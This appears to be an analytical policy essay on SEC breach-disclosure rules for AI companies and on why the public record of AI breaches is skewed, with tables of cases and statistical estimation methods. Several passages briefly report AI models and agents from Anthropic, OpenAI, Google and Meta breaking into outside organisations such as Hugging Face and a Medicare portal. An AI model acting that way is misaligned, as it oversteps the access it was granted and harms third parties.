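### How large AI companies stayed private

Item 1.05 applies only to companies that have to file regular reports with the SEC. A company must file once it lists its shares, or if it has too many shareholders. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a 2025 policy brief by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, explains how a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, made the shareholder count much less likely to force a company to file.

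In 2012, the JOBS Act raised the limit from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" investors, a category that covers people with high incomes or substantial wealth. Employees who receive shares as pay no longer count. A special purpose vehicle, a company that pools investors' money to buy shares, counts as one shareholder.

An AI company could have 1,200 accredited investors, 5,000 employees who own shares, and 20 special purpose vehicles that each represent 200 people. More than 10,000 people would have a financial interest in the company, but it would legally have only 1,220 shareholders, so it could stay private.

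Private companies can also raise unlimited amounts from accredited investors. Strauss and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised more than $50 billion in venture capital in 2025. They contrast these companies with Google and Facebook, which became too big to stay private under the old limit.

A private company can tell its investors about a breach confidentially. If a listed company shares material information about a breach with selected investors, a rule called Regulation FD generally requires it to make that information public, unless those investors have agreed to keep it confidential.

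### The listings of 2026

In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that three American companies could list that year at valuations above $1 trillion, which no American company had ever done on a US exchange. SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), published the prospectus in October and listed on 19 November. OpenAI, the developer with the best-documented withheld breach, was still private in early December, so Item 1.05 didn't apply to it.

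SpaceX has to judge whether an incident is material to the whole company, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. If someone stole the weights of xAI's best Grok model, the rule would require disclosure only if the theft mattered to an investor who might have bought the shares mainly for the rockets. The same theft might have been clearly material to xAI as a separate company.

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic appears to have reported an incident under Item 1.05 by early December. In Anthropic's case this is very weak evidence that nothing happened, since it had been listed for only 16 days. The rule also doesn't require a newly listed company to go back and report each of its old breaches.

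### Anthropic's prospectus

Any material past breaches should instead appear in the prospectus. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A prospectus doesn't need the cybersecurity section that the SEC requires in annual reports, but companies can't leave out facts that investors need to avoid being misled. Buyers can sue over a materially false prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

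The filing devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Many of the warnings concern what might happen in future. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports another, that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger, writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it wanted to claim a big mission but also to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

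A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The Ninth Circuit used this reasoning in 2021 to let shareholders' main claims against Alphabet proceed. The suit concerned the 2018 breach that Google took seven months to disclose, which involved a flaw in its Google+ social network. During those months, Alphabet filed two quarterly reports that referred investors to its earlier warnings about possible security failures and said there had been no material changes. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

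This matters for Anthropic because several of the risks an AI company would normally list had already happened by October 2026. Anthropic had exposed unpublished files and the source code of Claude Code, outsiders had used its restricted Mythos model, and its own models had broken into three organisations. The press or Anthropic had already made these cases public, so a general warning about such events would be unlikely to mislead investors much. It would be more likely to mislead them if Anthropic had kept another serious breach secret.

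Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company is due in 2027. In it, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, will require the company to describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and to say whether such risks, including those from previous incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. Anthropic could answer that they haven't, without naming any incident.

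### Stolen research at a $1.5 trillion company

Suppose an intruder copies an internal forum where researchers discuss the design of future models, much as happened at OpenAI in 2023, but this company is publicly listed and worth $1.5 trillion. The theft is clearly an incident under Item 1.05, so the company has to decide whether it is material.

It is easy to argue that the breach is not material. The company's products still work, no customer data is missing, and the company can repair its systems for a few million dollars. Some of the ideas in the forum will turn out to be wrong, and competitors may already know others. Within a year, the company will probably have moved on to better methods.

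The case for reporting is that the theft could lower the company's value. A young AI company's value depends heavily on future profits, which depend on staying ahead of competitors. If a fifth of the company's market value, or $300 billion, reflects an expectation that it will keep its technical lead, the expected loss is $300 billion times the chance that the theft ends that lead.

| Chance that the theft costs the company its lead | Expected loss | Share of the company's value |
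|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $300 million | 0.02% |
| 1% | $3 billion | 0.2% |
| 10% | $30 billion | 2% |
| 50% | $150 billion | 10% |

An investor would barely notice the first two losses among the ordinary daily movements of the share price. The loss at 10% is about as large as the fall that Amir and colleagues estimated for disclosing an attack of the highest severity, and many investors would want to know about it. At 50%, the theft would clearly be material.

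These figures are invented, but they illustrate that only some losses matter less as a company grows. An investigation costs about the same for a small developer as for a giant one, so the expense is less significant for the larger company. The value of a technical lead, however, may grow with the company. A listed developer therefore can't dismiss a theft of research just because the company has a high market value.

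The answer depends heavily on who the thief is. A hobbyist with no data centre has little chance of catching up with the company, while a well-funded competitor or a foreign government might. OpenAI's belief in 2023 that its intruder was a private individual would be one of the best arguments for not reporting the theft under Item 1.05. It would also be convenient for executives who didn't want to report it. If they didn't know who the intruder was, the SEC's advice to resolve doubts in favour of investors would favour filing.

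Executives could defend either answer for typical research discussions, and I expect most would choose silence. A report would be harder to avoid if the forum described an unreleased method that the company was counting on for its next model, or if model weights were stolen.

No outsider reviews the decision at the time. Shareholders or the SEC could challenge it later, but only after learning of the theft.

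### The banks' campaign for repeal

Banks have led a campaign to abolish Item 1.05. In May 2025, the American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, SIFMA, Independent Community Bankers of America and Institute of International Bankers petitioned the SEC to rescind it. The five trade groups repeated the request in April 2026 in their *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*. They also want to end the annual disclosures under Item 106.

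One of their objections is that public filings help attackers. A company may have to announce a breach before it has fixed the vulnerability, so other criminals learn that its defences are under strain. Ransomware gangs have also threatened to report victims to the SEC if they don't pay, and at least one carried out the threat. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner quoted in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026), adds that a filing can strengthen a gang's position in negotiations by confirming that the stolen data matters. Debevoise helped prepare a separate letter calling for repeal.

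The groups also argue that four business days is too short. Executives have to commit to a public account while the facts are still changing, and shareholders may sue them if it turns out wrong. Insurers might use a hasty filing to refuse a claim. The groups consider the national security delay too narrow and too complicated to help, because a company has to persuade several agencies within the same few days.

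Finally, they say that investors and the government can manage without the rule. Financial institutions already face at least ten federal requirements to report cyber incidents in confidence. Companies could inform investors under Item 8.01, which is voluntary, as many already do. According to a Debevoise count cited by American Banker, 29 companies used Item 1.05 in the two years after the SEC's 2024 statement, while 50 used Item 8.01.

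### Replies to the banks

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, told American Banker that calling these filings a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch". A company doesn't have to reveal which flaw the hackers used or how they got in. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America answered that just knowing a company was breached helps an attacker. In her view, AI systems could monitor the SEC's database for companies that report breaches and immediately scan their networks for weaknesses.

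American Banker cites assessments from 2024 and early 2025 in which Google and the British government found that AI mostly sped up familiar kinds of attack. That evidence is now old, since it predates both Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Dortch's scenario is therefore plausible, but it would apply equally to voluntary filings and press reports, and it isn't evidence that attackers have used an Item 1.05 filing this way.

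The four business days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material, which weakens the complaint about time. Half of the companies in Debevoise's first-year review filed within 4.5 business days of detecting the incident, although the rule would often have let them take longer. Some may have rushed because they misunderstood the deadline or feared the SEC. That would support the groups' complaint that the rule is confusing, but it would also be a reason to clarify the rule rather than abolish it.

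Repeal would let a company hold back news of a material breach at least until its next quarterly report, unless another rule required disclosure, because Item 8.01 is voluntary. Companies had similar freedom between 2010 and 2015, and Amir and colleagues found that they withheld news of some of their most serious attacks in that period.

The argument that confidential reports are enough is much stronger for banks than for AI companies. Bank regulators would still hear about a serious breach at a bank, but the state laws for AI developers don't cover a theft of weights that injures nobody. If the SEC repealed Item 1.05 before the federal rule for critical infrastructure took effect, a listed developer whose weights were stolen might not have to tell any American authority.

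Dalton accepts that sharing technical details with other defenders is different in principle from telling the public about a breach, but he argues that the two are complementary. To judge how well a company manages the risk, investors need to know how often it has serious incidents, which they can't learn from confidential reports.

### The case for wider disclosure

Strauss and colleagues propose extending the SEC's approach with a new item on Form 8-K for material incidents involving AI, such as a model that misprices loans or a failure that interrupts a service. Companies would also describe each year how they manage AI, who is responsible for it, and which suppliers they depend on.

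A study of 7,856 filings that mentioned AI between November 2022 and September 2025 found that listed companies rarely use Form 8-K for bad news about AI. A language model classified the filings with enough text, and about two-thirds of those were positive. The largest technology companies filed very few, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta, ten from Microsoft and nine from Alphabet. The study shows that companies like to announce good news, but it doesn't measure how many material incidents they left out.

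Item 1.05 has a more mixed record than they believe. They think the rule has worked, because companies now disclose breaches faster and in a more comparable form. Many companies do report quickly, but only 26 reported under the rule in its first year, and most of those described no material impact, so it can't have captured much of what happened.

A new item for AI incidents would do little about theft, which Item 1.05 already covers. The proposal to bring large private companies under the SEC's rules would matter more. It would count the people behind each special purpose vehicle, exclude fewer employees from the count, and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report. One suggested limit is $1 billion over the company's lifetime.

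OpenAI had raised far more than $1 billion by 2023, so such a limit would probably have made it a reporting company before its forum breach. But Item 1.05 took effect months after OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach, so it still would not have applied. The proposal would affect future breaches at OpenAI and at any later startup that grows as large without listing. It would also impose the full cost of public reporting on many private companies whose breaches pose little danger to anyone else.

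### The SEC's review in December 2026

The SEC's current leaders are more sympathetic to the banks than to Strauss and colleagues. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the rule in 2023, is now in the majority, American Banker notes. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106 so that it doesn't shame companies into changing their practices, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

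In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked for comments by 13 April on how to focus the requirements on material information. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K, so the SEC could finish the review without changing it. The banking groups still used their letter to ask the SEC to repeal Item 1.05.

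The SEC planned to propose changes to its disclosure requirements in October, according to the agenda summarised in Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*. On 13 November it published a proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which deals with executives' pay and would not amend Item 106. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing disclosure requirements remain in effect.

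Item 1.05 was still in force in early December, and the SEC doesn't appear to have formally proposed repealing it. To repeal it, the SEC would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and vote again. If it allowed 60 days for comments, as it did for the pay proposal, SpaceX and Anthropic would remain subject to the rule until at least February 2027.

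## How the public record of AI breaches is skewed

Anyone studying what AI companies lose, and how often, has to work from the breaches that became public. The table lists the 18 best-documented cases since 2022. The lag runs from the start of the breach, or from its discovery if no start date is public.

| Breach | Began or discovered | Became public | Lag | First revealed by | Legal duty to tell anyone |
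|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's thefts from Google | 21 May 2022 | 6 March 2024 | 655 days | Prosecutors | None |
| OpenAI's research forum | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024 | At least 15 months | Insiders, through a newspaper | Probably none |
| OpenAI's data bug | 20 March 2023 | By 24 March 2023 | Up to 4 days | Users | Possibly an EU regulator |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Late May 2024 | 31 May 2024 | Under a week | Hugging Face | Possibly data regulators |
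| DeepSeek's open database | Unknown | 29 January 2025 | Unknown | Security researchers | Possibly an EU regulator |
| OpenAI users' data at Mixpanel | 9 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 17 days | OpenAI | Probably an EU regulator |
| Mercor | About 24 March 2026 | About 30 March 2026 | About 6 days | The thieves | Yes, the experts affected |
| Anthropic's unpublished files | Unknown | 26 March 2026 | Unknown | A journalist | Probably none |
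| OpenAI's certificate (Axios tool) | Late March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 10 to 20 days | OpenAI | Apparently none |
| Anthropic's Mythos | 7 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | 14 days | Journalists | Possibly the EU's AI Office |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic | None clear |
| Break-ins by Google's Gemini | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | About 4 months | Journalists | None clear |
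| Mistral's software packages | 11 or 12 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 | Up to 1 day | A security firm | Possibly the AI Office |
| OpenAI's source code (TanStack) | 11 May 2026 | 13 May 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI | Apparently none |
| Medicare portal, by OpenAI's agent | June 2026 | September 2026 or later | Over 2 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 9 or 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 5 to 7 days | Hugging Face | Possibly EU authorities |
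| Break-in by OpenAI's model in Irregular's tests | Unclear | 4 August 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI | None clear |
| Break-in by Meta's model | Unclear | Early August 2026 | Unclear | Journalists | None clear |

Fourteen of these cases have dates precise enough to calculate a disclosure lag. The median lag is about two weeks, but the average is roughly three and a half months because Ding's thefts and the forum breach account for three-quarters of the total. The breached or responsible company was the first to disclose the incident in seven of the 17 cases where the first source is clear. No law clearly required a public announcement in any of the 18 cases, although Mercor had to notify the affected experts.

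### What 18 cases can show

These figures are weak evidence about breaches outside the table. The table includes only breaches that became public, and some of its 17 rows share a cause: four come from one testing firm's faulty environment, and two from the same poisoned software. Even if the 17 cases were separate events drawn at random from all breaches at AI companies, the true share that companies reveal themselves could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

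The short lags for 2026 are especially misleading. As of early December, any publicly known breach from 2026 must have come out within about 11 months, and both thefts of AI research in the table took longer than that. If an intruder copied another developer's research forum in January 2026 and the news took 15 months to break, as it did at OpenAI, the public would hear of it in April 2027. The table therefore can't show that companies have become quicker to disclose.

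The public record can show that some things are possible, such as a breach staying out of the news for more than a year even though many employees know about it. One good example is enough to show this, but it doesn't show how common such silence is.

### How selection changes the mix

The effect of selection on the record is easy to calculate if one assumes how likely each type of breach is to become public:

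recorded share of a type = (true share × chance of becoming public) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every type)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies suffer 50 thefts of personal data and 50 thefts of secrets such as research or model weights. If each theft of personal data has an 80% chance of becoming public and each theft of secrets has a 10% chance, the public record will contain, on average, 40 thefts of personal data and five of secrets. Personal data would then account for about 89% of recorded thefts but only half of actual thefts, and a reader who trusted the record would wrongly conclude that thieves mostly want personal data.

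Only the ratio of the two chances affects the mix. If both fell by half, to 40% and 5%, the record would shrink to 20 and 2.5 breaches, but the shares would stay at 89% and 11%. The mix of recorded breaches therefore can't be used to estimate how many are missing.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the public record contains 40 thefts of personal data and five of secrets, dividing each number by the chance that such a theft becomes public gives an estimate of the true total. The next table keeps that chance at 80% for personal data and varies it for secrets.

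| Chance that a quiet theft becomes public | Secrets' share of the record, if the true split is even | Secrets' true share, if the record is 40 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 6% | 67% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 11% |

The last column shows that the same 45 recorded thefts are consistent with secrets being a ninth of what thieves took or nine-tenths of it, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

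*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an AI incident has to pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect it, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and report it. The database's operators must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The biases at each stage multiply, so small differences at each filter can produce large differences in publicity. If a breach has an 80% chance of passing each filter, it has a 26% chance of passing all six. At 60% per filter, the chance is under 5%.

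A change in the share of breaches that become public can also look like a change in how many occur. If new rules raised the chance of a quiet theft becoming public from 10% to 20%, the record would show twice as many stolen secrets even if thieves took no more than before. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents and how widely they use AI, as well as how often a given amount of use does harm. Two-thirds of the cases in the first table became public in 2026. Part of that increase surely reflects more breaches, since AI agents were doing much more by then, but press interest and the companies' reviews of old tests also contributed.

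### Which breaches reach the record most easily

The bias towards personal data is the best supported by evidence. California's public list of breaches covers only personal data, and no state keeps a similar list of stolen research. The four AI breaches that exposed users' or workers' data or keys and have clear dates all became public within 17 days. The two thefts of research took more than a year to become public. One exception is that OpenAI announced a theft of source code after two days, though its users had to update their apps.

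Attackers, or people close to them, helped publicise the Mercor, Mistral and Mythos cases. Evidence about attackers who stay quiet is harder to find. The best evidence comes from Microsoft, which took more than six weeks to notice Russian state hackers in its executives' email. Microsoft has far more experience with such attackers than a young AI company does.

Insider theft mostly becomes public through prosecution, which requires an identifiable suspect, preferably one the police can arrest. The only evidence here is Ding's case, but the public record almost certainly underrepresents careful insiders, because they are less likely to end up in court.

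Item 1.05 applies only to listed companies, so they should be over-represented in the public record. There is little sign of this so far among AI developers, since none of the 18 cases came to light through an Item 1.05 report. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect little from securities filings. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had done harm and found that the companies responsible had reported fewer than 2% of them. In half of the 1,901 incidents that they could match to filings made before and after the incident, the company had never warned investors of that type of risk.

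Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of those that harmed society at large, for example by making public information less reliable. Most of these incidents aren't breaches, so the percentages don't apply to thefts of model weights. But they suggest that filings cover a company's own losses far better than losses to other people, and a theft of weights could cause both.

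Breaches at suppliers can become public in more ways. Several customers may each announce the same breach, and each can blame the supplier, as OpenAI did with Mixpanel. Ten of the 18 cases involved a supplier, a contractor or shared software. That may be because such breaches are more likely to become public, or because most attackers get in this way. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how likely each kind of breach is to become public.

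### Publicity about copied models

Companies also choose which hostile acts to publicise. The clearest example from 2026 is distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaches the terms of service.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the companies had been copying American models since at least late 2024, probably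 with the Chinese government's knowledge. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges in three months.

No breach-notification law seems to have required Anthropic to announce any of this, but it had unusually good reasons to do so. It had not lost customers' data or let anyone into its internal systems, so it had little to be embarrassed about. The accusation also supported a policy it favoured. Anthropic argued in February that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for restricting their export to China, and that Chinese labs' progress depended partly on American models. It also had less political reasons, such as helping other developers recognise the same pattern.

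There was no such campaign about copying between American companies. It came out in court on 30 April 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from being a nonprofit. Under questioning, Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the trial's biggest revelation so far, but noted that the practice is common in the industry.

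China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a spokesperson argued that developers everywhere, including those in the United States, learn from one another's models, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. Musk's testimony gives that argument some support, but the argument doesn't address the more specific charge of using thousands of false accounts to get round a ban. The Chinese campaigns may have been as large as Anthropic says, and the public may also know much less about similar behaviour in the United States.

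The published figures are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek over 14 days and 23 million for Moonshot over three months, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how widespread distillation is among Chinese developers. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones.

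### Why the record might be unusually full

Outsiders arguably know more about breaches at AI companies than about those in most other industries. Reporters compete for any news of OpenAI or Anthropic, and some very small lapses have made headlines. Fortune, for example, ran a story about unused blog images, which few other companies would have attracted. After the Mythos case, IANS Research quoted a commentator who listed Anthropic's other security lapses, including a software interface released without authentication.

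Even private AI companies are named in other companies' documents. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors found 999 filings in the SEC's public database that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before it had published a prospectus. The writer says most companies preparing to list have almost no such filings. AI companies' employees also talk to the press, and the forum breach might still be secret if two of them had not done so.

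All this probably makes the record fuller, but not necessarily less skewed. In the earlier example, suppose press attention raises the chance of publicity from 80% to 95% for thefts of personal data, and from 10% to 15% for quiet thefts. The record would then contain 55 of the 100 thefts instead of 45, but thefts of personal data would still make up 86% of the record. To correct the balance, reporters would have to be especially good at uncovering quiet thefts. Leaks from staff could help them do that, because employees may know about a theft that left no trace outside the company, though in the one clear example the leak took 15 months.

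*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that individual incidents will get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that this probably already outweighs growing public interest.

### What incident databases inherit

Researchers who study AI failures often start from public databases, and most of these depend on the same press coverage. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group the reports into incidents. In the spring of 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of those submissions. Most contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about it, so the database's contents depend partly on what a small group of people reads.

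The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. It held 9,218 incidents at about the same time. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a report published weeks after the first as a second incident. News of the break-ins during Irregular's tests came out in instalments over seven weeks, so this method could count that story several times.

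A quiet theft from an AI company may also go unrecorded because it may not count as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database's short definition of an incident is an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). A break-in by an AI agent easily fits this definition. The case is less clear when a person copies model weights from a server, because the AI system is what was stolen and nobody may have been harmed yet. The database's editors apply a growing set of rules to such borderline cases and could decide either way.

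A company's fame also affects which failures are recorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the companies that the database most often names as having deployed the system involved: Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and the robotaxi company Cruise. These companies do run a lot of AI, but editors are also much more likely to run a story about a failure at one of them than about the same failure at an unknown company.

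The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of reporting lags, from the date of each incident to its first report. Like the table at the start of this section, the chart omits incidents that nobody has reported yet, because they have no lag to plot. Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in such databases as a minimum. That is a sound way to use the databases for breaches too, as long as someone first removes the duplicates.

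### Estimating what is missing

Researchers could anonymously survey security staff at AI companies about whether their employer has kept a breach quiet in the past two years. Many would be afraid to answer honestly, so researchers can ask each person to toss a coin privately, say "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. One person's "yes" then doesn't prove that they know of a hidden breach, but researchers can still estimate how many people do. If 60% of the group say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the group know of a hidden breach.

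That privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 39%. The survey would also count people rather than breaches, so ten colleagues who knew about one theft would look like ten thefts. A survey of this kind might still work, since the lawyers and investigators whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed were willing to describe some unflattering habits. A confidential archive of incidents might also help. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions that MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, was developing one.

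**Overlap between lists.** Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then checking how many of a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the reasoning. If the tagged share of the second catch is about the same as the share of all the fish caught the first time, then

total ≈ (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ number on both lists

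If journalists know of 20 breaches and court records reveal 15, with 10 on both lists, then journalists found two-thirds of the breaches in the court records. Their 20 are therefore probably about two-thirds of all breaches, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists contain 25 different breaches, so about five are missing from both.

The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every breach is equally likely to be on them, but neither is true here. If journalists get many of their stories from court records, the overlap might be 14 instead of 10. The estimate would then fall to 21.4, barely more than the 21 breaches on the lists, and the record would look almost complete when it wasn't.

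Anthropic accused seven labs of distillation and US agencies accused six, with five on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 7 × 6 ÷ 5, or 8.4 labs. Eight are already on at least one list, which implies that almost none are missing. But the lists are probably not independent, because Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities. They also cover only Chinese companies, so xAI, whose founder has admitted to some distillation, could not have appeared on either.

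Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so comparing the two would have a similar problem. Statisticians can partly correct for dependence between lists. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) addresses this, and cites earlier uses of capture-recapture on people who avoid being counted, such as heroin users and cannabis growers. But no adjustment can account for a type of breach that has no chance of getting onto any list.

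Insurers routinely estimate claims for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies this approach to data breaches, which companies may discover months or years late. In its simplest form, if 60% of breaches normally surface within a year and 12 from the past year have surfaced, there were probably about 20, eight of which haven't surfaced yet. This would correct the misleadingly short lags of 2026. The method can't estimate breaches that never surface, and it assumes that delays will follow the same pattern as in the past.

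Insurers also learn of some breaches that the public doesn't, because policyholders make claims. But claims cover costs such as lawyers, notification letters and lost business, and a theft of research may produce few of those. Breached companies' lawyers also often refuse to give insurers anything in writing. Even records of ordinary breaches are often incomplete. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found 13,808 recorded breaches over 13 years for which nobody had stated how many people's records were involved, and had to fill in the numbers by assumption.

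Court and securities filings about other matters sometimes reveal what companies had earlier kept secret. Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's founding, and the distillation of OpenAI's models emerged only because a lawyer asked about it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. A private company could have kept that delay to itself.

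Documents released through lawsuits and share listings probably offer the most promising way to estimate how many breaches stay secret, because the reasons for a lawsuit or listing often have little to do with the reasons a breach became public. If ten old breaches turned up in such documents over the next few years and the press had already reported four of them, the estimated chance that a breach of that kind becomes public would be around 40%. Researchers would need to wait for enough cases, and they would learn most about companies that get sued often or decide to list. They would learn nothing about thefts that the companies never detected, since no internal document would record them.
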